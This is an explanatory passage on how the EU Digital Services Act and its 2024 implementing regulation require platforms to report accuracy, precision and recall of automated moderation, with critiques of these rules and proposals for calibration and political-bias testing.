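Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services, apart from most small firms, to disclose indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. This could reveal that a system works well in English but badly in Estonian, though a post that mixes German and Turkish has no obvious place in the breakdown.

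The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a reporting format in which platforms must give accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of moderation system. This seems to mean that a company using both an older classifier and a language model must give figures for each. The largest platforms report every six months, and the first period under the new format was July to December 2025.

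The instructions specify these measures "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense for recall. A platform can't work out what share of violations it caught unless it also samples the posts it left up.

Davy calls the accuracy indicators that platforms have published under the DSA "essentially meaningless" and argues that the law mostly requires counts of actions and appeals. This criticism of the law is partly out of date because the new format requires precision and recall. Davy also says that Meta does not publish its precision, but Meta began doing so in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

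Whether anyone can trust the figures is a separate problem. Zornetta (2026) considers the independent audits required by Article 37 one of the law's most important answers to platform claims that outsiders can't verify. Davy says the first audits did not really address how to measure whether moderation works, and sees another possible route in Article 40, which gives approved researchers access to platform data.

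Neither Meta's reports nor these DSA reporting duties cover calibration or political framing. Adding both would take fairly little work. Meta already has people label samples of the content it acts on, so it could publish the models' confidence scores alongside the share of those actions that were right. That would show whether high scores on flagged posts are reliable, but not whether the models are overconfident about the posts they leave up. Meta could test political framing without new labels by running the same posts with and without a party's name and publishing how many decisions changed, and in which direction.
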